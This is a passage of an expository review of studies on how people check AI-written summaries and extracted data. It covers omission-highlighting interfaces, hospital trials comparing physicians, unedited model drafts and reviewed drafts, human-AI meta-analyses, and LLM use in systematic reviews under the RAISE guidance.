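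Lawyers using the prototype to improve one summary see the transcript, the summary and the results of the checks side by side, and decide which changes to make. Lawyers choosing between two summaries see shared facts in green and facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow. The screen also lists nuggets missing from both. Clicking on a nugget's citation opens the testimony.

The list of missing nuggets makes omissions visible, as the list of candidate facts does at a stage gate. But it may be long, and it can't include a fact that the model failed to extract. Farzi and colleagues hope to let lawyers add their own nuggets and mark the vital ones, so that experts would apply their judgement earlier.

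They did not test the prototype with lawyers. The prototype used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write summaries and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to check them. Both models are from 2024, and a current model would probably extract and compare facts better. Lewis works for Nextpoint, a legal software company that supported the project.

### Showing what the summary left out

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue more generally for displaying omissions. Irrelevant material in a summary is usually only an annoyance because readers can ignore it, but they can't recover a missing fact from the summary alone. Which facts matter also depends on the reader, since one doctor may be looking for chronic conditions and another for signs that a new treatment could cause harm.

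They conclude that testing a model in advance can reveal problems but can't show that its next summary will suit the user. The user has to check that summary at the time, with help from the interface. For instance, the interface could group the omitted material by topic, pick out rare items, or summarise everything that was left out.

Doshi-Velez and Glassman recognise that the second summary could leave out the same important fact. They also accept that testing in advance may be enough for a narrow, repetitive job, such as summarising clinical notes for one hospital department. Their paper includes no experiment, so it can't show whether reviewers would find more omissions this way.

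### A map of the source documents

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one way of making gaps visible in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*. They built a screen for checking a summary of many documents, with the summary on the left and each source document as a card on a large canvas.

A model splits every summary sentence into separate claims. For each claim, the software finds source sentences with a similar meaning or many of the same words. A model then labels the claim as supported, contradicted or without enough evidence, and the software highlights the passages behind the label. One sample sentence stated that Hurricane Harvey strengthened over unusually warm water and reached land as a Category 5 storm. The sources supported the claim about the water but described a Category 4 storm. Splitting the sentence made the error easier to see because the two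 claims were checked separately.

The team designed two ways to arrange the cards. In the summary-guided layout, the most relevant documents are on the left, and a card's height on the canvas reflects the part of the summary it relates to. If *w*(*j*) measures how closely the document matches summary sentence *j*, its vertical position depends on

*μ* = Σ *j* × *w*(*j*) / Σ *w*(*j*).

Suppose a document matches the first sentence with a strength of 0.8, the third with 0.2 and no others. Then *μ* is (1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / 1 = 1.4, and the card sits near the top, beside the start of the summary.

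In the source-guided layout, documents on similar topics sit close together, and a marker for each summary sentence appears near the documents it draws on. A cluster of documents with no markers nearby suggests that the summary missed a topic. In an example with 60 news articles, half on business and half on science, all the markers were near articles about infrastructure. A group of 26 documents, on subjects such as dark matter and fast jet engines, had no markers nearby.

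The team recruited 18 people for the user study through a university mailing list. Each person used both layouts and a plain list of documents, in varying order, with a different collection of 60 news articles each time. Per layout, they completed seven tasks on relevance, such as identifying the topics in the collection or the document most relevant to the summary, and three on consistency, such as finding a claim that the sources contradicted. The links, highlights and labels were the same throughout.

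| Average result | Plain list | Source-guided | Summary-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct, out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Minutes for all tasks | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand (lower is easier) | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |

More than half of the improvement in correct answers came from the tasks of identifying the topics in the collection and estimating how many documents discussed a particular topic. Of the 18 participants, 14 more identified the topics correctly with the source-guided layout than with the list. This supports using a map to look for missing topics, but it does not show that a map helps people find a single missing fact, such as a drug allergy mentioned in one document out of 60. Some participants said the list lacked interactive features that the other layouts had, so the arrangement of the cards may not explain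 the whole gain.

The layouts made little difference to how well participants judged whether the sources supported a claim. When participants had to select the documents a label was based on, they were more confident with the summary-guided layout than with the list, but no more accurate. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether such a layout works.

The study can't show whether linking statements to sources improves checking, because every participant had the links. Every participant also saw the model's labels and explanations beside the evidence, much like the DeepMind display that led raters to follow wrong verdicts. Xu and colleagues argue that reviewers can catch a wrong label because the passage is there to read. They report no test with deliberately wrong labels, which would show how often reviewers catch them. Hiding the label until the reviewer has read the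 passage and made a judgement could reduce the risk of following a wrong one.

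## Trials of people alone, models alone and both together

The experiments with planted errors and different displays measured how people check a model's output. An organisation also needs to know whether the finished report is better than one written by the expert or the model alone. Several hospital studies have compared finished documents, and two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, cover other kinds of work.

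### Why a trial needs three arms

A trial of human validation needs three groups, called arms: people working alone, the model working alone, and people reviewing the model's drafts. Researchers compare the reviewed drafts with the work people did alone to tell whether the model helped, and with the unreviewed drafts to tell whether the review helped.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people classified items with and without an AI's prediction, using the same kind of screen for each task.

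| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people working with the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. Without the AI-alone arm, the combination would have looked like a success. The bird task was the only one in which people and the AI together did better than either alone.

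None of the hospital studies below could test role division, because they lacked a fourth arm in which the same experts used the same model without fixed roles.

### Three arms in Kyoto

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, published in October 2026, reports a trial that ran at Kyoto University Hospital from 18 February to 14 March 2025. Seventeen physicians from the eye department each wrote a discharge summary and then a referral for six invented patients, with conditions such as cataract and retinal detachment.

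Eight of the physicians reviewed drafts from CocktailAI, a tool that extracts facts from the record and puts them into a template. The tool used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The other nine filled in the same templates by hand, and physicians in both groups could copy text from the record. For the model-alone arm, the team saved each draft before the physician edited it.

Five ophthalmologists rated the documents without being told which arm each one came from. The table gives their average scores out of 10 for overall quality, with 95% confidence intervals.

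| | Physician alone | Unedited draft | Reviewed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 (6.3 to 7.6) | 6.0 (5.5 to 6.5) | 7.8 (7.4 to 8.2) |
| Referral | 6.8 (6.2 to 7.4) | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.8) | 8.0 (7.6 to 8.4) |

These intervals assume that the documents are independent, although each physician wrote several. In the team's main analysis, which allows for this, reviewed referrals scored 1.17 points higher than the physicians' own (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.93). Reviewed summaries scored 0.84 points higher, but chance could explain the difference (−0.24 to 1.91). The evidence that reviewing a draft works better than a physician writing alone is therefore clear for referrals but only suggestive for summaries.

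The raters also scored six aspects of quality, including how fully a document covered the record and whether it contained invented content. Reviewed drafts did better than the physicians' own documents on nearly all of them, and unedited drafts usually came last. But unedited drafts scored about as well as the physicians' documents on possible harm to the patient and, for summaries only, on fitness for clinical use.

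Reviewing drafts did not clearly save time. Physicians working alone took about seven minutes to write a summary and just under three to write a referral. Reviewing a draft was about 59 seconds faster for summaries and 53 seconds slower for referrals, but either difference could be due to chance. Together, the two differences would save about six seconds per patient.

The team suggests that referrals vary more in their wording, so physicians had more to change in a fixed template. Task order may also have mattered. Everyone wrote the summary first, so physicians working alone already knew the record when they started the referral. Those reviewing drafts knew it too, but still had a second draft to check.

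### How far to trust the Kyoto result

Eight physicians reviewed drafts and nine wrote alone, so one unusually careful physician could shift a group's average. The team had assigned 21 physicians, but three from the first group and one from the second withdrew for lack of time. They did so before learning their group, so dislike of the tool can't explain the withdrawals, but the remaining groups may be less alike than the original ones.

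The model-alone arm contains 48 drafts of each kind, one for each pairing of reviewing physician and patient. But these were probably eight nearly identical copies of each of six drafts, because the team ran the model at a setting that makes its output almost the same each time.

A single ophthalmologist rated all the documents about a given patient. A strict rater would therefore mark down every arm equally, but one who preferred a certain style might favour one arm. All five raters were co-authors of the paper, and the department that ran the trial had helped develop the tool. The raters could also often tell which arm a summary came from, correctly identifying 76% of those that physicians had written alone and 60% of the reviewed ones, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three arms.

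The Kyoto team registered the trial on 18 September 2025, six months after it ended. Researchers normally register a trial in advance so that outsiders can check whether they changed their measures after seeing the results. The team published its plan with the paper and reports that it finished the plan before enrolling anyone, but readers cannot verify this.

The scores also don't count errors, so they can't show what share of the errors in a draft the physicians found or whether the physicians added new ones.

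### When the draft scores higher than the physician

The emergency-department study in Seoul had the same three arms, but their ranking was different. Song and colleagues had six physicians write discharge notes for 50 patients by hand and then, after an hour's break, edit the model's drafts for the same patients. Three other emergency physicians rated the notes out of 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

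| | Physician alone | Unedited draft | Reviewed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Usefulness to clinicians | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The unedited drafts were more complete and more correct than the handwritten notes, and editing lowered both scores slightly. Editing also made the notes more concise, so physicians may have cut facts that the raters wanted. The drop in correctness is harder to explain, unless the physicians introduced mistakes.

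The fall may not be real, however. The raters saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and might have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the only clear difference was that the reviewed notes were more concise than the drafts. The raters also agreed less about correctness than about anything else.

While editing, five of the six physicians removed the drafts' one invention, the splint and dressing described earlier. A single correction in 50 notes barely affects the average scores, but it could matter to the next doctor who treats that patient. Song and colleagues did not report whether the physicians also filled the drafts' six omissions, so the study gives no detection rate for missing facts.

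The median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. This probably overstates the saving, because every physician had already written a note about the same patient by hand. The Kyoto trial avoided this problem by using different physicians in each group.

Five of the six physicians also kept most of the model's wording. Text overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.83 between the reviewed notes and the drafts, and 0.69 between the reviewed notes and the same physician's handwritten notes. The sixth physician's reviewed notes were about as close to the handwritten ones as to the drafts. A reviewed document can therefore be mostly the model's work or mostly the reviewer's, even under the same protocol.

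Better drafts probably explain much of the contrast with Kyoto. The Seoul team had trained its model further on 592 discharge cases from the same hospital, while the Kyoto tool used a general-purpose model. A physician could also write one of the Seoul notes in about a minute, while the Kyoto documents took several times as long.

### What the amount of editing shows

Hospitals can easily measure how much reviewers change a draft. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested the amount of editing as a measure of draft quality, using 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. Each admission had two summaries of the hospital course, one written by the patient's own clinicians and one drafted by Epic's tool with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

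Ten residents (physicians in specialist training) edited both versions without being told who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. On average, they changed 31.5% of the text in a model-written version and 44.8% of the text in a physician-written one.

The team calculated the percentage as

share edited = character changes ÷ length of the longer version.

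The number of changes is the fewest characters that someone must add, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited text. In an invented example, a resident corrects "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a hospital course of 1,800 characters. This could be the most important edit to the text, but it counts as one character, or less than 0.06% of the total, far less than rewriting three harmless sentences would.

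The model's texts were also about a quarter longer, so the same number of changes gives a lower percentage. Residents changed an average of 617 characters in the model's texts and 782 in the physicians' texts, a difference that could be due to chance. But they added much more to the physicians' texts, an average of 359 characters compared with 197, which suggests that those texts had more gaps.

Eight experienced hospital physicians then made 200 paired comparisons of the edited versions, again without being told the source. They found the edited model texts more complete. When judging which version had less invented or wrong content, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, preferred the physician's version in 52 and the model's in 19. Most of the 52 preferences were slight. Overall quality did not clearly differ.

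Residents changed less of the model's text than of the physicians' and left more errors in it. They may have trusted the model too much, or three minutes may not have been enough to correct its errors. Small and colleagues can't separate these explanations because nobody rated the texts before editing. If the model's drafts had started with many more errors than the physicians' texts, the residents could have reviewed both equally well and still left more errors in the drafts.

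The study's one advantage over the other hospital studies is that residents reviewed texts by physicians and by the model under the same conditions. They also found much to change in the physicians' texts, which trials usually leave unreviewed. If such changes are improvements, the better reports that a hospital credits to a model may come partly from having a second person review the text.

The tool has changed since then. The earlier models could not take in a long record at once, so the tool had to summarise its own summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. The team says newer models do not need this step and that Epic has added links from each fact to the notes.

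### A trial without the unreviewed output

Duke Health in North Carolina built its tool, Scout, around such links. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and Scout searches the patient's record and writes an answer. Each claim links to its source, and for clinical notes the user can open the relevant passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested the tool with 20 physicians, nurses and other staff in seven specialties.

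Each participant completed a structured task for ten patients, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They used Scout for five patients and only the ordinary record system for the other five, in random order. They had to verify Scout's work through its links or in the record. The senior physician who had designed the task scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method the participant had used.

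The typical time fell 37.6%, from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. The team had decided in advance to accept a quality loss of up to half a point, and the results rule out a larger loss. Completeness rose by 0.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.24). Accuracy rose by 0.20 and relevance by 0.05, but both changes could be due to chance.

Participants found the work less demanding with Scout but felt they had performed slightly worse, an impression that did not match the scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have tracked down themselves.

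The senior physicians never scored Scout's unchecked answers. Those answers might have scored just as well as the checked ones or much lower, so the trial can't show how much the participants' checking helped, if at all.

A separate automated check fills a small part of the gap. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared Scout's unreviewed claims with the patients' records. It flagged 51 claims across 70 answers as unsupported or incorrect, and 47 of the answers had no flagged claims.

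The team then checked all 187 claims in five of the answers by hand. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17, but the record supported 11 of those. Of the other six, two were true but lacked a proper citation, and four were wrong, or about 2% of the 187 claims. The main faults were using outdated information that a later note contradicted and putting symptoms in the wrong category. Five answers are too few for a reliable rate, and counting false claims does not reveal omissions.

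### Outcomes that nobody measured

Studies of clinical drafts have mostly tested the model's text alone. The Kyoto paper lists 16 earlier studies, 14 of which assessed only unedited drafts. The other two timed physicians as they reviewed drafts but measured quality only before review, so neither could show whether physicians had saved time by checking less carefully. The list leaves out the Seoul study, which a year earlier had measured both the time physicians took and the quality of the drafts after review.

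| Study | People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No count of errors found, missed or added |
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether reviewers restored missing facts |
| Small and colleagues | Only after another physician's editing | No | Yes | Quality before editing |
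| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Automated check only | Yes | Expert scores for unreviewed answers |

None of the four studies tested whether the next doctor could find the treatment plan in a document or made a different decision because of an error. Experts scored how good each document looked, which may not match how well it works. Raters who have to check many documents against long records may also miss the same plausible errors as the reviewer. The studies can therefore detect differences in completeness or style more easily than in rare but serious mistakes.

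### The average across many experiments

Few studies have looked at documents, so the evidence on whether people and models do better together comes partly from other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most used older kinds of AI, not language models.

To combine experiments with different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues divided each difference in average performance by the spread of individual scores, the standard deviation. With a small correction for sample size, this gives a measure called Hedges' *g*. For complementarity it is roughly

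*g* = (average together − average of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation.

If scores typically vary by 10 points and people and models together average 2 points less than the better of the two alone, *g* is −0.2. A positive *g* means the combination did better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

The overall result was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so people and models together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But they did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). An organisation that compares its model-assisted reviewers only with unaided experts could see a large benefit and miss that the model would have done better by itself.

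The baseline is demanding because it uses the better performer on each task, person or model, and an organisation choosing a protocol may not know in advance which that will be. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare errors with very serious consequences, even when they lower average performance. The invented splint in Seoul is a mild example of an error that review can remove without raising the average score.

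The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

The two hospital studies with three arms fit this pattern. In Kyoto, physicians wrote better documents than the model, and reviewed drafts were better than either. In Seoul, the model's drafts were more correct than the physicians' notes, and the reviewed notes fell in between. Two studies are too few to confirm the pattern for documents, but they suggest that a result like Kyoto's may not hold once the model's drafts improve.

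The kind of task mattered too. For decisions between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the results, *g* was −0.27. For open-ended creation, such as writing text or making images, it was 0.19, although the interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. A reviewer both decides whether each statement is right and rewrites text where needed. The negative average for decisions may therefore apply to checking a draft, even though writing a summary counts as creation.

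### Experiments that divided the task beforehand

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Rajpurkar and Topol argue for separate roles because of the weaknesses of that arrangement. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise suggest that decisions might have improved if the AI had done only the parts it was clearly better at.

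Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. They supplied four results, with an average *g* of 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). These results are the meta-analysis's most direct evidence on role division, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a large benefit from no effect or a moderate loss. The interval also includes −0.23, the average for all the experiments, so dividing the task may have made no difference.

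A rough calculation shows how much more evidence researchers would need. The interval extends about 0.645 on either side of the average, and this distance shrinks with the square root of the number of experiments. To distinguish an average of 0.22 from zero, researchers would need about

3 × (0.645 ÷ 0.22)² ≈ 26

experiments of a similar size and variety, instead of three.

The same team's newer and larger meta-analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. In the edition of 26 October 2026, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), so newer AI has not removed the problem. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, include a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this research still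 can't test complementarity.

Experiments with some division of labour, such as people and AI handling different subtasks, had better results than those without (p = 0.005 in the comparison with people alone, p = 0.031 in the comparison with the better of the two). This is the strongest sign so far that dividing the work helps, but the paper's text gives no effect size for these experiments, so their results could still fall short of complementarity.

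Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They compared many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a p-value of 0.031 could easily arise by chance. The experiments also differed in other ways. Researchers who divide a task probably choose one that is easy to divide, and people and AI might do well together on such a task however they shared the work. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to fixed roles or free use of the same model could rule this out.

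AI also did most of the work on the meta-analysis. OpenAI models searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the data, including whether each experiment divided the labour. The team checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked another 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The encouraging result depends on correctly recording which experiments divided the labour, but the paper gives no separate accuracy figure for this.

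### Whether the studies describe the same arrangement

An average can also mislead if it combines studies of different working arrangements. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, examined this problem in research on "human-AI teaming". They read 86 papers in full, chosen to cover a wide range of arrangements. From titles, abstracts and similar information, 74 had looked like direct evidence about people working with AI, but the team classified only 38 of those that way after reading them. Many of the others offered theory or background instead of observations of people at work.

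The word "team" did not reliably indicate who worked with whom. Of 27 papers about one person using an AI, 14 described their results in terms such as teamwork or coordination. One paper that the audit discusses tested endoscopists who watched videos of lesions with AI support. Another observed physicians and nurses working with an AI in simulated intensive care. Only the second can show how colleagues coordinate with each other.

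Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. In document review, this can change what a result means. A reviewer may work more carefully if a manager reads both the draft and the reviewer's changes than if nobody sees the edits. If a second reviewer sees the first one's corrections, their reviews are no longer independent. Because Shi and colleagues selected the papers for variety, their counts don't show how common these gaps are across the field.

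The audit also gives a reason for caution about using one model to check another, because agreement between models from different companies was weak evidence that they were right. Shi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each sort the 86 papers twice, using titles and other summary information. All four runs agreed on whether 53 of the papers counted as direct evidence, but the team decided differently on 17 of those (32%) after reading the full text. In *AutoAnalysis*, models read the full papers before the final selection, which should prevent some of these errors, but the two models could still misread a paper in the same way.

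A model's draft never passed from one reviewer to another in the four hospital studies, so the studies can't show whether reports improve when a junior physician edits the draft, a specialist adds an interpretation and a senior colleague signs the result.

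## Studies inside systematic reviews

A systematic review summarises all the studies on a question, such as whether exercise prevents falls. Several reviewers divide the work, following a protocol written in advance that sets out how they will find, select and combine the studies. Researchers have used this procedure to test models by replacing one reviewer with a model and measuring what changes.

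### How two reviewers check each other

A typical review goes through these steps:

1. The team writes the protocol, which defines the question, the studies that count and the data to collect.
2. Two people separately read the titles and abstracts, then the full papers, and decide which studies to include. Reviewers call this screening.
3. Two people separately copy the same items from each included study into a form, such as the number of patients, the dose and the result. This is data extraction.
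4. They judge the risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in a study's design may have distorted its result.
5. After each of these steps they compare answers, and settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person to decide (adjudication).
6. The team combines the results and writes its conclusions.

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health evidence, wants teams to choose their methods before starting a review because judgements made during it could affect the findings. In *Beyond Mechanical Load*, a 2025 review of tendon injuries in sport, two people independently screened 499 papers. A language model helped only with laying out the extraction tables, and two reviewers then checked every entry against the original paper.

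Systematic reviews use a second screener because one person can miss relevant studies. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that someone screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. If two people each missed 13% of relevant studies and their misses were unrelated, they would both miss only about 1.7%.

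This procedure suits experiments because each reviewer records a separate answer for each item. Researchers can give one role to a model, leave the rest of the review unchanged, and compare the answers one by one. They call this a study within a review. The steps can also be automated individually. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with TrialMind, a system for searching, screening and extraction.

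### The model extracts and a person verifies

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study run within six reviews already under way. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2023 and 2024 (2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) extracted data from 63 studies, and a person verified the results. The teams also extracted the same data in the usual way, without AI. Adjudicators judged the differences without knowing which method had produced each answer.

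| | AI, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items handled correctly | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of the available data captured) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted data that was right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Studies had about 148 items on average, and the AI-assisted method made about 13 errors per study, compared with about 16 for the human method. The rates of major errors were too close to tell apart. Almost everything either method extracted was right, and missed items were the most common error in both. About a tenth of the available data was still missing after a person had checked the model's work.

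The confidence intervals for the two accuracy figures do not overlap, but they seem to assume that related items are independent, as the unadjusted intervals from Kyoto do. The two-point advantage is therefore less certain than it looks.

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. They did not report how accurate Claude's output was before anyone checked it, so readers can't tell how many errors the checkers removed.

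*Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment*, published in January 2025, compares the model alone with the model plus a person. On 107 trials of complementary medicine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Moonshot-v1-128k were at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help. If accuracy rose from exactly 95% to exactly 97%, people removed a net two errors in every five. Data extraction took 14.7 minutes with a model and a person, compared with 86.9 minutes by conventional methods. Risk of bias assessment took 5.9 minutes, compared with 10.4.

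When a model extracts data for a systematic review, most of the remaining time goes to human checking. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025), the model took 26.6 seconds per study, while the whole process, including human review, took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than human extraction. A faster model would save little more time, so a team that wants to go much faster has to check less.

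### The model replaces one of two reviewers

In the second arrangement, a person and a model extract the data separately and a third party settles their disagreements. The person doesn't see the model's answer first, which removes the most direct cause of automation bias. The team saves only the time a second person would have spent, because the first still reads every paper.

Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, compared the model's answers with those of human reviewers on papers from an ongoing review. They also repeated the extraction to see whether the answers stayed the same, since a second reviewer whose answers change each time creates random disagreements. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025) measured consistency by running Meta's Llama 3 ten times on each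 of 116 data fields, so that a field with seven identical answers scores 70%. For 173 fields from 24 articles, the team also asked whether each answer would be usable if a person acted as the other reviewer.

Both studies compared the model with people and used the results to draw conclusions about a person-model pair. Neither put such a pair's results through adjudication and assessed the finished dataset, so the evidence for pairing is more indirect than the evidence for verification.

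How well a human-AI pair works depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on data extraction for meta-analyses. The information they extracted was usually correct, but all three models left out key information. Task-specific prompts raised sensitivity by up to 15%.

A model like this can still be a useful second reviewer, because when the person finds a figure that the model omitted, the two forms differ and the third person looks at the paper. If both omit the figure, the forms match and nobody looks again, so an organisation that uses this arrangement should check some of the fields that both left blank as well as the disagreements.

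### The model does the whole review and people audit

Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, leads the development of otto-SR, which uses models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the tool was not publicly available by 2026. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and his team compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers before using it to redo published reviews.

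Screening covered 32,357 citations from five reviews. The tool kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, and the researchers kept 81.7%. The tool excluded 97.9% of the irrelevant citations and the researchers 98.1%, so the tool let through roughly 65 more irrelevant papers. In data extraction, which covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies, the tool was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers 79.7%.

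The two studies don't show that the model does better alone than with a checker. Gartlehner and colleagues reported a lower score, 91.0%, for Claude plus a person, but Cao's team extracted about nine items per study and Gartlehner's about 148, probably including many harder ones. The human comparison groups also scored very differently, at 79.7% and 89.0%.

The team then used otto-SR on 12 Cochrane reviews with 146,276 citations. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Because the team was updating the reviews as well as reproducing them, some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews. After two people had reviewed every discrepancy, a result became statistically significant in the new analyses for two reviews and lost significance for one.

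That audit would have missed any mistake common to otto-SR and the published review, because people examined only the places where the two differed. A team starting a new review has no published version to compare with, so it would need another way to choose what to audit, such as a random sample.

otto-SR's own web page (2025) claims that the tool did about 12 work-years of research in two days. The abstract of the revised paper gives no time, and any fair figure would have to include the hours that people spent on the discrepancies.

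The screening results also support a less drastic use of AI, as a second screener alongside a person. If the person missed 13% of relevant studies, the model missed 3.3%, and every study that either kept went forward, the pair would miss at most 3.3%, and only about 0.4% if their misses were unrelated. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different reviews. Flemyng and colleagues suggest adding AI as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone.

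### How researchers make the reference answers

All these percentages depend on an answer key made by people. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* describes a common method. Two medical students independently extracted data from eight orthopaedic studies and resolved their differences, and then a trainee surgeon verified the result. The team treated the verified data as the gold standard for judging models from late 2025.

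Such a key limits what a study can detect. Suppose it is wrong on five items in 100. A perfect model would score 95%, while a model that made the same five mistakes would score 100%. A model that was 97% accurate would score about 92% if its errors were unrelated to those in the key. The customised ChatGPT, with reported agreement of about 91% and 89%, could therefore be more accurate than the people or less accurate.

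Blinded adjudication is a better method. When a model and a person disagree, someone checks the paper without knowing which answer came from the model. Cao's team built its answer keys for extraction and risk of bias this way, starting from the original reviews. For screening, the team used the original reviewers' decisions unchanged, so the tool was marked wrong whenever it kept a study that those reviewers had wrongly excluded.

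An earlier version of the Gartlehner study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls its reference "enhanced human data extraction". Adjudicators also need judgement because some items have more than one acceptable answer. The two methods gave different answers on 22.8% of items, but their published error rates add up to only 20%, so the adjudicators must have accepted both answers on at least 2.8% of items. Gartlehner and colleagues list this subjectivity as a limitation.

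A further problem with published reviews is that a model may have seen them in training. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper. Gartlehner and colleagues used unfinished reviews, which makes it much less likely that the model had already seen the answers.

### What RAISE asks of authors

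Review organisations have turned these concerns into guidance called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence adopted its aims in the joint statement by Flemyng and colleagues. Authors remain responsible for the whole review. They may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour, and they must keep it under human oversight and report its use fully.

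Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as which studies to include, what data to extract or how strong the evidence is. They don't generally have to declare help with spelling or grammar. The declaration covers the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose, the reasons for trusting it, its limitations and any interest the authors have in it.

RAISE uses "verification" to mean a person checking the output and "validation" to mean testing whether the tool performs well enough in the review at hand, which differs from the usual language of reviewing drafts. Cochrane reproduces five categories of use from the 2026 edition. Some of the examples below come from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, an interpretation of the guidance by the software company Nested Knowledge.

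| Category | What authors must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acknowledge the limitations | Getting a first sense of the literature |
| Human verification required | Usually read the entire output and correct it | Drafting a protocol |
| Validation within the review required | Test the tool on this review | Screening and data extraction |
| Exploratory or supplementary | Rework the output extensively, or only add it to established methods | Extra searches |
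| Not acceptable | Avoid it | Using a language model to combine results across studies |

The second and third categories differ in how much human checking they need. A team that has tested its extraction tool may be able to stop checking every item, but someone still has to read all of a drafted text.

In *Right tool, right job* (June 2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane advises authors to verify the output of every tool based on a language model or test the tool within the review. She also lists reasons to reject a tool, such as performance claims that rest only on its developers' studies. By that standard, the otto-SR results need independent confirmation before anyone relies on the tool.

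Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreed standard for acceptable performance. Cochrane has set its own limits for a study of two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, in roughly 15 review updates. It will stop using a tool for extraction if the tool's sensitivity falls below 92% or if more than 3% of items contain major errors. In the Gartlehner study, sensitivity was 89.4% with AI and 86.5% with the human-only method that reviewers already use, so both would have fallen below Cochrane's limit. The two studies may count omissions differently, but if people can't meet the limit either, a tool's failure to meet it would be a poor reason to prefer human extraction.

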